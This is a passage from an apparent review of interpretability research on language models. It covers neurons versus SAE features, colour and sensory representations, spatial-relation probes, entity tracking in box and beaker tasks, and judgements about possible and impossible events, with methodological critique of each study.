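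This work supports SAE features more than the random baselines might suggest. Most of the features do not align with the lens directions, but later layers strongly amplified the few that align best, in some layers more than the lens directions themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls the lens an imperfect approximation but expects that it could become as useful to auditors as SAEs, while being easier to make.

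In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generate ordinary-language descriptions of activations without labelled examples.

### Back to single neurons

Other researchers have returned to units that the network already contains. Besides attention, each layer has a block of thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, a, from the activation and adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. This has the same form as a feature's contribution in an SAE, but the model itself does the calculation, so the neuron cannot be a product of someone's dictionary. (These neurons are not the individual numbers of the residual stream.)

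Researchers had largely stopped using neurons as units of analysis because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. Small sets of neurons carried out the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Anthropic had used SAE features to trace the same kind of chain from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento.

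*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

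Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to study how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still readable. If a brick's weight is stored the same way, a search for one "bricks are heavy" neuron will fail, but neurons for masonry, building materials and heavy loads may all contribute to the answer.

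The company Goodfire reached similar conclusions about neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy, as with the label test for SAEs. A stricter test replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only the damage that any such simulation could repair.

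Cammarata, who co-wrote that work, draws a much broader conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several functions, and that most of these neurons have expanded from one subject into related ones. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Smaller image models have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have neurons for specific cars. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but warns that the figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one thing. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters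 (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

When labels are available, neurons have the same practical weakness as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they steered models about as well as trained methods. A graded property such as weight may be harder to detect from individual neurons than a topic or a name. Even if every neuron had one clear role, a model could represent how heavy a brick is by adding up small contributions from hundreds of neurons, and a researcher would still need a direction in the residual stream to read the total.

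## Colour, touch and other sensory qualities

Forbes and colleagues found that BERT did better on what objects are for than on how they look or feel. Colour allows the most precise test of this weakness, because scientists have measured how different any two colours look to people. Researchers can compare those differences with the differences between a model's activations for the colours' names.

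Most of them use a colour space called CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates. L is its lightness, a is its position between green and red, and b is its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In its simplest version, the distance is

ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

The smallest colour difference people can notice under controlled conditions is about 2.3. The colours (50, 20, 10) and (50, 21, 12) differ by 2.2, so most people would struggle to tell them apart.

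A text-only model receives no colour input, but phrases such as "blood red" and "sky blue" contain clues about colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that people blind from birth have a good grasp of which colours are similar.

### Comparing two sets of distances

Abdou and colleagues used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. For 18 common names, such as "red" and "turquoise", they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that people had given that name. They then recorded activations for the same words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models from 2018 to 2020. The words appeared alone, in sentences from the web, or in templates such as "the skirt is red".

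An activation has far more than three dimensions, so the team could not compare positions directly. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares only the distances within each space. The invented values below illustrate the method for three colours.

| Pair | Difference in CIELAB | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 40 | 0.2 |
| red and blue | 110 | 0.6 |
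| orange and blue | 130 | 0.5 |

Red and orange are the closest pair in both columns, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders. Two of the three comparisons between rows therefore agree. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, which is 0.33 here. It is 1 for identical orderings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

For words in web sentences, the best layer of BERT reached 0.26 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.25, so about 63% of comparisons agreed. RoBERTa reached 0.33 for words on their own, but scores in that setting varied widely between layers. The match disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. On the template sentences, BERT's score rose with model size, from 0.08 for the smallest version to 0.24 for the largest. But static word vectors reached 0.23, so the words that tend to occur near each colour name could account for most of the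 match.

The team also trained a linear probe to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the average activation for the names people gave it. BERT and ELECTRA had selectivity scores of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for simple word statistics. This test is weaker, though its scores look more impressive. With only 18 names, the probe can learn where each name belongs from its training labels, just as a probe for map coordinates can learn where each country is. The control could not detect this because it shuffled colours among individual chips, so no name had a consistent colour to learn. A better control would swap colours between whole names.

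Colour names matched perception less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they describe many different things. This fits the idea that models learn about colour from descriptions of objects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this study as an example in discussing the separate philosophical question of whether such a match could make a word refer to a colour.

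### Agreement between languages and between models

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and more languages. They tested five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and one that also accepts images. Their main data were 8,521 colour descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green" and its Spanish equivalent, "verde oscuro".

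Their measure, centred kernel alignment, first turns every distance d into a similarity:

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance. K is 1 for two identical colours and approaches 0 for very different ones. After centring and rescaling the table of similarities for each space, the method multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Two identical patterns score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0 in a large sample.

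The match between English descriptions and CIELAB peaked at about 0.2 in the early layers and had fallen by about 80% by the final layer. Within the same model, different languages matched each other much better, with pairs averaging 0.56 to 0.71 at the start of the network and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages and reflects how people name colours more than how colours look.

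Two other results weaken the case for perception further. In a check on smaller samples, the match with CIELAB was highest at layer 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, before any layer had processed the text, when a description's vector is just the average of its tokens' fixed vectors. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar vectors there because they share a word, and the colours also look fairly similar. The match was 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions containing a basic colour word, but only 0.07 to 0.10 for others, such as "dull teal". It may therefore come largely from shared words rather than from anything the layers compute.

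A linear probe on Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, but it could have done so by learning which colour words count as warm. Loyola and colleagues also report that such probes do best in the layers that best match CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. The evidence for this link is weak, because only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

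The gap between the scores for language and perception may be somewhat exaggerated, because this measure tends to give higher scores on small samples and several languages have fewer than 300 descriptions. Loyola and colleagues advise using the scores to compare layers, not as absolute measures of how well a model represents perception.

Even a high score between languages would not show that a model represents colours as people see them. If many languages have a common phrase equivalent to "black and white", a model might place the two words close together in every language, although no two colours differ more in lightness. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they would probably make the same mistake, and their agreement would be evidence of a pattern in the text.

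Agreement between two models is more informative when they learned from different data. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" moves its representations closer to those of models trained only on images or only on sound. Prompt wording can therefore affect how much sensory structure a researcher finds.

### The right order with the wrong distances

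Models can capture the order of colours without accurately capturing the distances between them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an OpenAI embedding model's vectors for colour names follow the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. However, *Color Me Correctly* (2025) reports that distances between colour names in text embeddings correlate only weakly with distances in every colour space it tested. The names instead cluster by hue.

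Training on images does not necessarily remove this distortion. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that hues form a circle in models that accept images, but that the hues people call "green" bunch together. Colour names and images both seem to shape the circle.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared the distances between activations in four open models with human judgements of similarity for colour, musical pitch, taste and emotion. In the middle layers, colours formed a circle and tones formed an arc from low to high. The match with human judgements usually weakened in later layers, although it lasted longer for emotion and was less stable for taste.

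The prompts make the results for colour and pitch hard to interpret. Singh and Chopra gave each colour as a code such as #9B081A, which specifies its amounts of red, green and blue, and each tone as a frequency in hertz. A model could produce much of the circle or arc by comparing the numbers in the prompt. Taste is a better test in this respect because the prompts named substances such as quinine, but the match for taste was the least precise. Singh and Chopra say that a similar arrangement is not evidence of human-like perception.

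### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Psychologists cover more of the senses by asking people to rate words. In the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The Glasgow norms include qualities less directly tied to the body, such as pleasantness and size.

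In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings. They compared the answers with the human norms for 4,442 words that appear in both collections, and used the full Glasgow list for the non-sensory qualities. The study measures the models' written ratings, not their activations.

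For each model and quality, the team checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Type of quality | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six of the sensory and motor successes. Another analysis compared how the ratings arrange words relative to one another. It found the same decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor qualities in the two GPT models. In the Google models, sensory and motor qualities trailed non-sensory ones by about the same amount.

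These failures are notable because the standard is fairly easy to meet. One person's ratings are noisy, so a model that reproduces typical opinions can agree with individual raters better than the raters agree with one another. GPT-4 did this for sight and touch. Both GPT models also did well on size, which was classed as a non-sensory quality, so the models did not struggle with every physical property.

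The motor result may be flawed because the human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, while the models received a description. For this reason, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) leaves these ratings out of its own tests of language models.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The team measured how visual each of the 18 qualities is by correlating its human ratings with those for sight. The more visual qualities improved more in the newer models, and this relationship explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. But the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways, so images may not be the cause.

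Later results suggest that text-only models can improve greatly without images. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to colour, sound, emotion and 11 other qualities. The table gives correlations with human ratings for some of the models.

| Model | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 |
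| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The Llama and Qwen3 models in the table are text-only, and their sensory scores rose sharply with size. Versions of Qwen3 that accept images gave less human-like ratings overall than the text-only versions (0.52 against 0.70 at 8 billion parameters), though the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training. Still, text-only models can now reproduce sensory ratings. Their weakness on motor ratings has lasted longer, although the motor score here comes from a single question about self-motion.

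A model's ratings may also match people's poorly because of how it uses the scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. The similarity between its ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on words left out of the training. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the similarity for English words to 0.58. Ratings for one set of words contain little direct information about how unrelated things smell or feel, so the model had probably already learned much of what it needed. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also raised the similarity for motor ratings, from 0.11 to 0.35.

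### What models mention without being asked

A model that gives good ratings when asked about smell may still not mention smell when describing something. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this, mainly with abstract words, by asking models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. For "sympathy", the example answer was "hug, friends, joy, sun". Another language model sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, inner states, social situations and verbal associations.

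The best model's lists had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models did much better on the rating task, where the best reached 0.76 out of a maximum of about 0.87. On the 93 words in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the maximum for ratings and 32% for free lists.

GPT-5.4 produced about as many sensory and motor properties as the other frontier models, but often gave them for different words than people did. Inner states made up 14% of its answers, compared with 33% of people's, and verbal associations made up 45%, compared with 26%. The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

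Chlapanis and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap for concrete words, although they call the gap specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, with a human maximum of 0.92. Those scores cover several kinds of property, so they do not show how much of the gap is sensory.

To find out whether sensory information is present inside a model, the team searched SAE features in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They had another model write ten sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, removed the noun, and took the features active just before it as candidates. They then measured how strongly each candidate was active when Gemma was about to list properties of the 751 rated nouns, and correlated these measurements with the human ratings.

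For most qualities, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with human ratings. With 751 words, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.2, even in a search through thousands of features. Some features tracked human ratings better than the model's own answers did. This matters most for sensory qualities, where the smaller model's answers had a correlation of −0.09 with people's.

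It is less clear that these features represent sensory qualities. One feature that had a correlation of 0.58 with sensory ratings was active mainly on edible foods. Foods have strong tastes and smells, so a feature for the topic of food would track these ratings even if it contained no information about how food tastes. Another feature, with a correlation of 0.43 for self-motion, was active on forceful or momentous events. Both come from a public database that covers only some layers, and they are not the best features the team found.

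The team then fixed the best features at a high strength while the 4-billion-parameter model listed properties. The sensory feature increased sensory and motor properties by 5.3%, the motor feature increased them by 4.7%, and a feature for social content increased social properties by 14.7%. So the features influence what the model writes, but the sensory and motor effects are small, and a feature for food could produce the sensory increase by making the model mention more food. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the steering as a basic check on their labels and the whole SAE analysis as exploratory.

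### What touch adds

*TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that accept images, including Claude Opus 5, on questions about individual objects. Knowing what bottles usually weigh does not help a model decide which of two opaque bottles is full. Five people handled objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a glove with 132 pressure sensors. The models had to compare two video clips and say, for example, which bottle held more liquid or which pillow was softer.

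The models were right 66.4% of the time when the answer was visible, as with a transparent bottle, and 49.8% of the time when it was hidden, where guessing would give 50%. The gap remained among tasks that had both visible and hidden versions, so harder tasks cannot explain it.

The team next summarised the glove's readings and wrist movements as 34 numbers and added them to the prompt as text. Accuracy on the hidden properties rose to 62.9% with the video and 68.7% without it. The models could therefore use touch information given as text, but only when comparing two objects. For questions about a single clip, such as how tightly a cap is screwed on, accuracy with both video and touch was 51.1%, close to the 48.4% expected from guessing. The models probably could not tell what counts as a high reading on that glove.

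## Where objects are: spatial relations and box contents

Whether a cup is on the shelf or in the sink is situation state, meaning that a model has to work it out from what the text has described so far. The model can't store the answer as it can a town's latitude, which is the same in every text. Researchers have studied position mainly through simple spatial relations between two objects and through boxes whose contents change.

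### Above, below, left and right

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of three-dimensional space in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They combined 61 household objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) to write prompts such as "The mug is above the desk." They then trained a linear probe to identify the relation from the activation at the last token before the full stop, holding out a tenth of the objects for testing.

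The probe was right 100% of the time at all three layers tested, but every prompt states the relation in words. Attention can copy "above" to the end of the sentence, where the probe only has to detect that word. Testing on new objects does not rule this out, since the relation words stay the same.

The arrangement of the directions is more informative. If the model represents space, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and to the right". The team checked this in the full space of 3,072 dimensions and again after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few dimensions along which the vectors vary most. The table gives their results for layer 24. In every row, 0° is a perfect score.

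| Test | Full space | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| "left" is the opposite of "right" | 15° | 5° |
| "above" is the opposite of "below" | 63° | 12° |
| "in front" is the opposite of "behind" | 84° | 6° |
| Sums match diagonals, two dimensions (average of 4) | 67° | 6° |
| Sums match diagonals, three dimensions (average of 12) | 70° | 20° |

In the full space, only "left" and "right" point in nearly opposite directions. "In front" and "behind" are almost at right angles, as two unrelated directions would be. After PCA, nearly all the directions are arranged as their meanings suggest.

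### How a projection can create a compass

PCA can make directions look much more orderly than they are. Suppose a model gave each relation word a dimension of its own:

- above: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- below: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- left: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- right: (0, 0, 0, 1)

All four directions are at right angles, so "above" is no more the opposite of "below" than it is of "left". They still form a perfect compass on a flat map whose horizontal coordinate is the fourth number minus the third and whose vertical coordinate is the first minus the second. "Above" lands at (0, 1), "below" at (0, −1), "left" at (−1, 0) and "right" at (1, 0). PCA would produce this map if "above" and "below" were even slightly opposed in the full space, and "left" and "right" were too.

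The sums can improve on the map in the same way. Suppose the vector for "above and right" is (1, 0, 0, 1, 3), and no other relation uses the fifth dimension. The angle between this vector and the sum of "above" and "right" is about 65° in the full space but 0° on the map, which leaves out the fifth dimension.

The actual angle of 67° still indicates some shared structure, since two random directions would be almost at right angles. But prompts about diagonals contain the words "above" and "right", and those words alone could produce this much overlap. The results are consistent with a small, orderly arrangement of relations that makes up only part of each vector, but they do not show that the model represents the mug and the desk as located in a space.

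To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added them to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. In 100 trials per relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front of" and 5 times for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this cannot explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

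The directions clearly affect the answer, but a change made just before the model responds may only make the word "above" more likely, without changing how the model represents the mug's position. A better test would check whether a model steered to answer that the mug is above the desk also answers that the desk is below the mug.

### Positions the text does not state

A model can't answer by copying a word if it has to infer the relation. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with chains of relations, such as asking where C is relative to A if A is left of B and B is above C. The best linear probes predicted the answer with an R² of only 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.38 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. R² was about 0.4 in both models for the final position of a point after a series of moves and rotations, and about zero for the direction someone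 faces after several turns.

Part of the drop is due to the models' limited ability to infer positions. Qwen answered only 49% of the English chain questions correctly, and a probe cannot recover a position that the model has not computed. Still, the contrast with the perfect scores for stated relations suggests that those scores depend heavily on the words in the prompt.

Qwen seems to have used the positions it did represent. Patching in middle-layer activations from another prompt moved its answers towards the position in that prompt. An and colleagues also trained SAEs and found that the features for different spatial tasks overlapped by only 12% to 18%. They conclude that the model has no single representation of space that serves all the tasks. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because they trained the SAEs at the best layer for each task, and dictionaries from different layers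 would differ anyway.

### The beaker experiments

Describing changes to a container's contents is another way to make a model infer positions, because a text usually states the change but not the result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix. They fitted linear probes to BART and T5, whose encoders let each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the activations at a beaker's first description can contain information about its final contents. The probes got those contents exactly right for about 75% of the beakers.

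The team also tested whether the models used this information. They gave T5 one text in which the first beaker is drained and another in which the second is. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, so that both beakers should count as empty. After the swap, 75% of the instructions T5 wrote were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

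Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that the probes' success came almost entirely from easy cases. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had become empty, which a probe can often infer from one instruction, such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these two groups combined, but 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4% of cases.

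Li and colleagues reported the 62.7% baseline themselves, and a probe on a network with random weights reached 64.9%. Their swap also relied on draining, so it shows that T5 used the effect of one instruction but not that it could combine several. A thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), tested language models' predictions on the same beakers and reached the opposite conclusion.

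Kim and Schuster then designed a task without these shortcuts. Each of seven boxes holds up to three objects, drawn from a list of 100 that includes a book, a rock and a brain. Up to 12 operations put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes, and no operation simply empties a box. Of the models they prompted, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a strong random baseline. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 listed its contents correctly in just over a quarter of cases. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the test to open models and found that pretraining on code improved performance.

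### A running picture or a search?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, solve a version of this task. A prompt lists what is in each of seven boxes, describes several changes and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The model could track the contents of all the boxes and update them after every change, or it could search the text for the relevant sentences only when it reaches "Box 1" at the end of the prompt.

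The team trained two kinds of linear probe on the activation at the last token, "the". Global probes, one for each of the 100 objects, predict which box the object is in, if any. Local probes predict only whether the object is in the box the question is about. If the model kept an up-to-date representation of what is in every box, the global probes should predict that the watch is in Box 4 even when the question is about Box 1.

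For objects that the text mentions, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 (guessing gives about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The model had therefore kept track of the objects, but not of which box each was in, at least not in any form a linear probe could read.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, though, because the global probes choose among eight answers and the local ones between two. With seven boxes, only about one mentioned object in seven is in the box that the question names, so a local probe that always answered "no" would be right roughly 86% of the time. Two more useful measures are how many of the box's objects the local probes find and how often they are right when they place an object in the box.

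| Where the probe reads CodeLlama-13B | Objects in the box that it finds | Objects it places there that are there |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in each sentence that describes a change | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| Last token, "the" | 63% | 57% |

By these measures, the contents become readable only at the very end, which is what a search would produce. However, for the sentences that describe changes, the team probed only the last layer, so they could have missed a tally the model keeps in its middle layers.

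Tang and colleagues also found no evidence that the model replays the changes in order once it reaches the question, applying the first in early layers and the rest in later ones. If it did, a probe for the box's original contents should be most accurate at an earlier layer than a probe for its final contents, but they didn't find this pattern. Both results held in the larger Llama-3.1-70B too.

A more powerful probe might detect a running record of where objects are in the model, but it could also end up tracking the objects itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories in which people carry objects between rooms. If Mary is holding a football and a sentence says she walks into the garden, the football is now in the garden too, although that sentence does not mention it. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B located objects correctly 42.0%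 of the time.

Liu also built a decoder that infers where each person is and who is holding what, then applies the rule that an object moves with its holder. It was 98.1% accurate, but it reached 98.5% without any of Qwen's layers, using only the fixed input vectors for the words of each sentence. The decoder could track the objects by itself, so its accuracy is not evidence that Qwen tracks them.

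### How the model finds what is in a box

Tang and colleagues next traced how CodeLlama-13B retrieves an object after a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows information from one attention head to another. Four groups of heads form a chain:

1. At the "1" in the "Put" sentence, heads in early layers record where the watch comes in the order of objects in the text.
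2. At the "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to the earlier "1" and copy this record.
3. At the last token, "the", more heads copy the record from the "1" in the question.
4. Also at the last token, heads in later layers use the record to find the watch and make "watch" more likely as the next word.

The middle of this chain carries the object's place in the order, not its identity. The team showed this by patching the last token's activation from another prompt into the original. Both prompts ask about Box 1. In the original, the correct answers were the apple, which is first in the opening list, and the photo, which is the second object the text adds. In the other prompt, the correct answers were the second object in the list and the first one added. Patching the middle layers could make the model name the jade and the map, which hold those positions in the original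 prompt but are in other boxes.

Much the same chain of steps retrieves the objects from the opening list. The first two steps use mostly different heads, but those in the first step do the same job, and the record has the same form. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other ways the model can find an object, without using order. It can look for the group of words that contains the name in the question, or it can follow a pointer directly to the answer's token.

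This chain explains how the model retrieves one object, but the task can require several. When a box held objects from both the opening list and a "Put" sentence, CodeLlama's answer included all of them only 19% of the time. It often included one set and left out the other. The first word of the answer was right 91% of the time, and the team traced the chain only in those cases.

### The "removed" tag

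Handling the removal of an object is a different problem, because the model has to avoid naming something that the text links to the box. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object as the next word when the text included a sentence removing it and when it didn't. The sentence lowered the object's rank relative to the other objects in the text, even when the question was about a different box, though the effect was weaker in that case.

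For the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could decode the jar's removal both from the activation at "jar" and from the one at "2". Erasing this information at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at "2" did not. The model therefore seems to tag the jar as removed without using the information about which box it left.

In the original task, this shortcut never causes an error. Each object is in only one place, so an object that has left its box should not appear in any answer. But the team expected the tag to cause errors in three new situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly left the object out.

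| What the text describes | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the one in Box 0 is removed | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

This is some of the best evidence in the study because the researchers predicted the errors from the model's internal activity before looking for them. Erasing the tag also restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's errors with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but in only 24% of those with the peach, where the answer also depends on which event came last.

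The pills example is a cleaner test than the hat example, where a person might also assume that the instruction gives the wrong box number and that the hat is gone. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never left the peach out of its answer, so it must be able to override the tag or use something else as well. The team looked for the attention heads that carry the tag to the answer but did not find them, so this account is less complete than the one for "Put".

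### Better than people at stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found that large models are better than people at following where objects are in a story. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where one object ended up. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket and puts a wallet in the box, and the question is where the coin is.

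Among 48 people who had to write the answer, accuracy fell from 87% for a single object in one place to 65% for three objects in three places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% throughout. Replacing the objects with invented words or with unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not guessing from where such objects usually are.

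This is compatible with what Tang and colleagues found, since a model can answer these questions very well by searching the text. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the destination in the last sentence that moves the object. A model can find that sentence when it reaches the question, without having tracked anything else. The comparison with people therefore favours a system that is good at looking things up, because people had up to 40 seconds to read the story and then 15 seconds to answer, while a model's attention can go back to every word.

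In the boxes task, the model has to do the reverse and list what a place contains. It must combine several objects mentioned in different sentences and leave out those no longer there. Even a large model makes many errors. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents correctly 91% of the time after one change to the box, but only 57% after seven.

Drożdż and Heilbron also report that a model with only 410 million parameters did as well as people, but in an easier format, where the model only has to give the right continuation of the story a higher probability than a wrong one. In some of the printed examples, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentions, so a model could reject it without knowing where the object was.

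They acknowledge that one cannot tell from answers alone which method a model uses, and propose looking for the mechanisms from the boxes task in models that are reading stories. Stories that require a model to combine sentences would also help. If Mia puts a key in a bag and then carries the bag to the attic, the last sentence about the key mentions only the bag. A model has to combine both sentences to answer that the key is in the attic, as it does when Mary walks into the garden with the football. It could still wait until the question appears to combine them, so researchers would also need to probe for the key's location before then.

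In all these experiments, the models answered immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the contents of every box after each change. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each step then depends on only a short stretch of text. The up-to-date list of contents would then be in the model's written text, and anyone could check it without a probe.

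## Possible and impossible events

A model could store the fact that fire is hot without representing what fire does to a drink. To judge whether someone could chill a drink using fire, it has to combine that fact with the physical rule that hot things warm whatever they touch. Its training text also probably doesn't contain the answer, because people rarely write about chilling drinks with fire, or with unusual things that would work.

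*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a story from earlier research on people. Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater to use instead. People find it more sensible for her to fill it with leaves than with water. Both are unusual fillings, but only leaves would stay in the sweater.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) sort events into four categories. They wrote 70 sets of phrases in which only the ending changes.

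| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink using | Baking a cake inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | possible and common | ice | an oven |
| Improbable | possible but unusual | snow | an air fryer |
| Impossible | breaks a law of nature | fire | a freezer |
| Inconceivable | makes no sense in any world | yesterday | a sigh |

Fire that chills drinks could exist in a story with different laws of nature, but it is hard to imagine a world in which someone uses yesterday as a tool. The boundary between improbable and impossible events matters most for physical rules, because it depends on how things behave physically. Snow and fire are both strange ways to chill a drink, but snow would absorb heat from the drink and fire would add heat to it.

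When 149 people sorted the phrases, their answers matched the researchers' labels 96% of the time for probable phrases and 83% for inconceivable ones, but only 63% for impossible and 55% for improbable ones. They called impossible phrases nonsense 24% of the time. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People must therefore use something besides likelihood to separate these two categories.

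### When the impossible sentence is more probable

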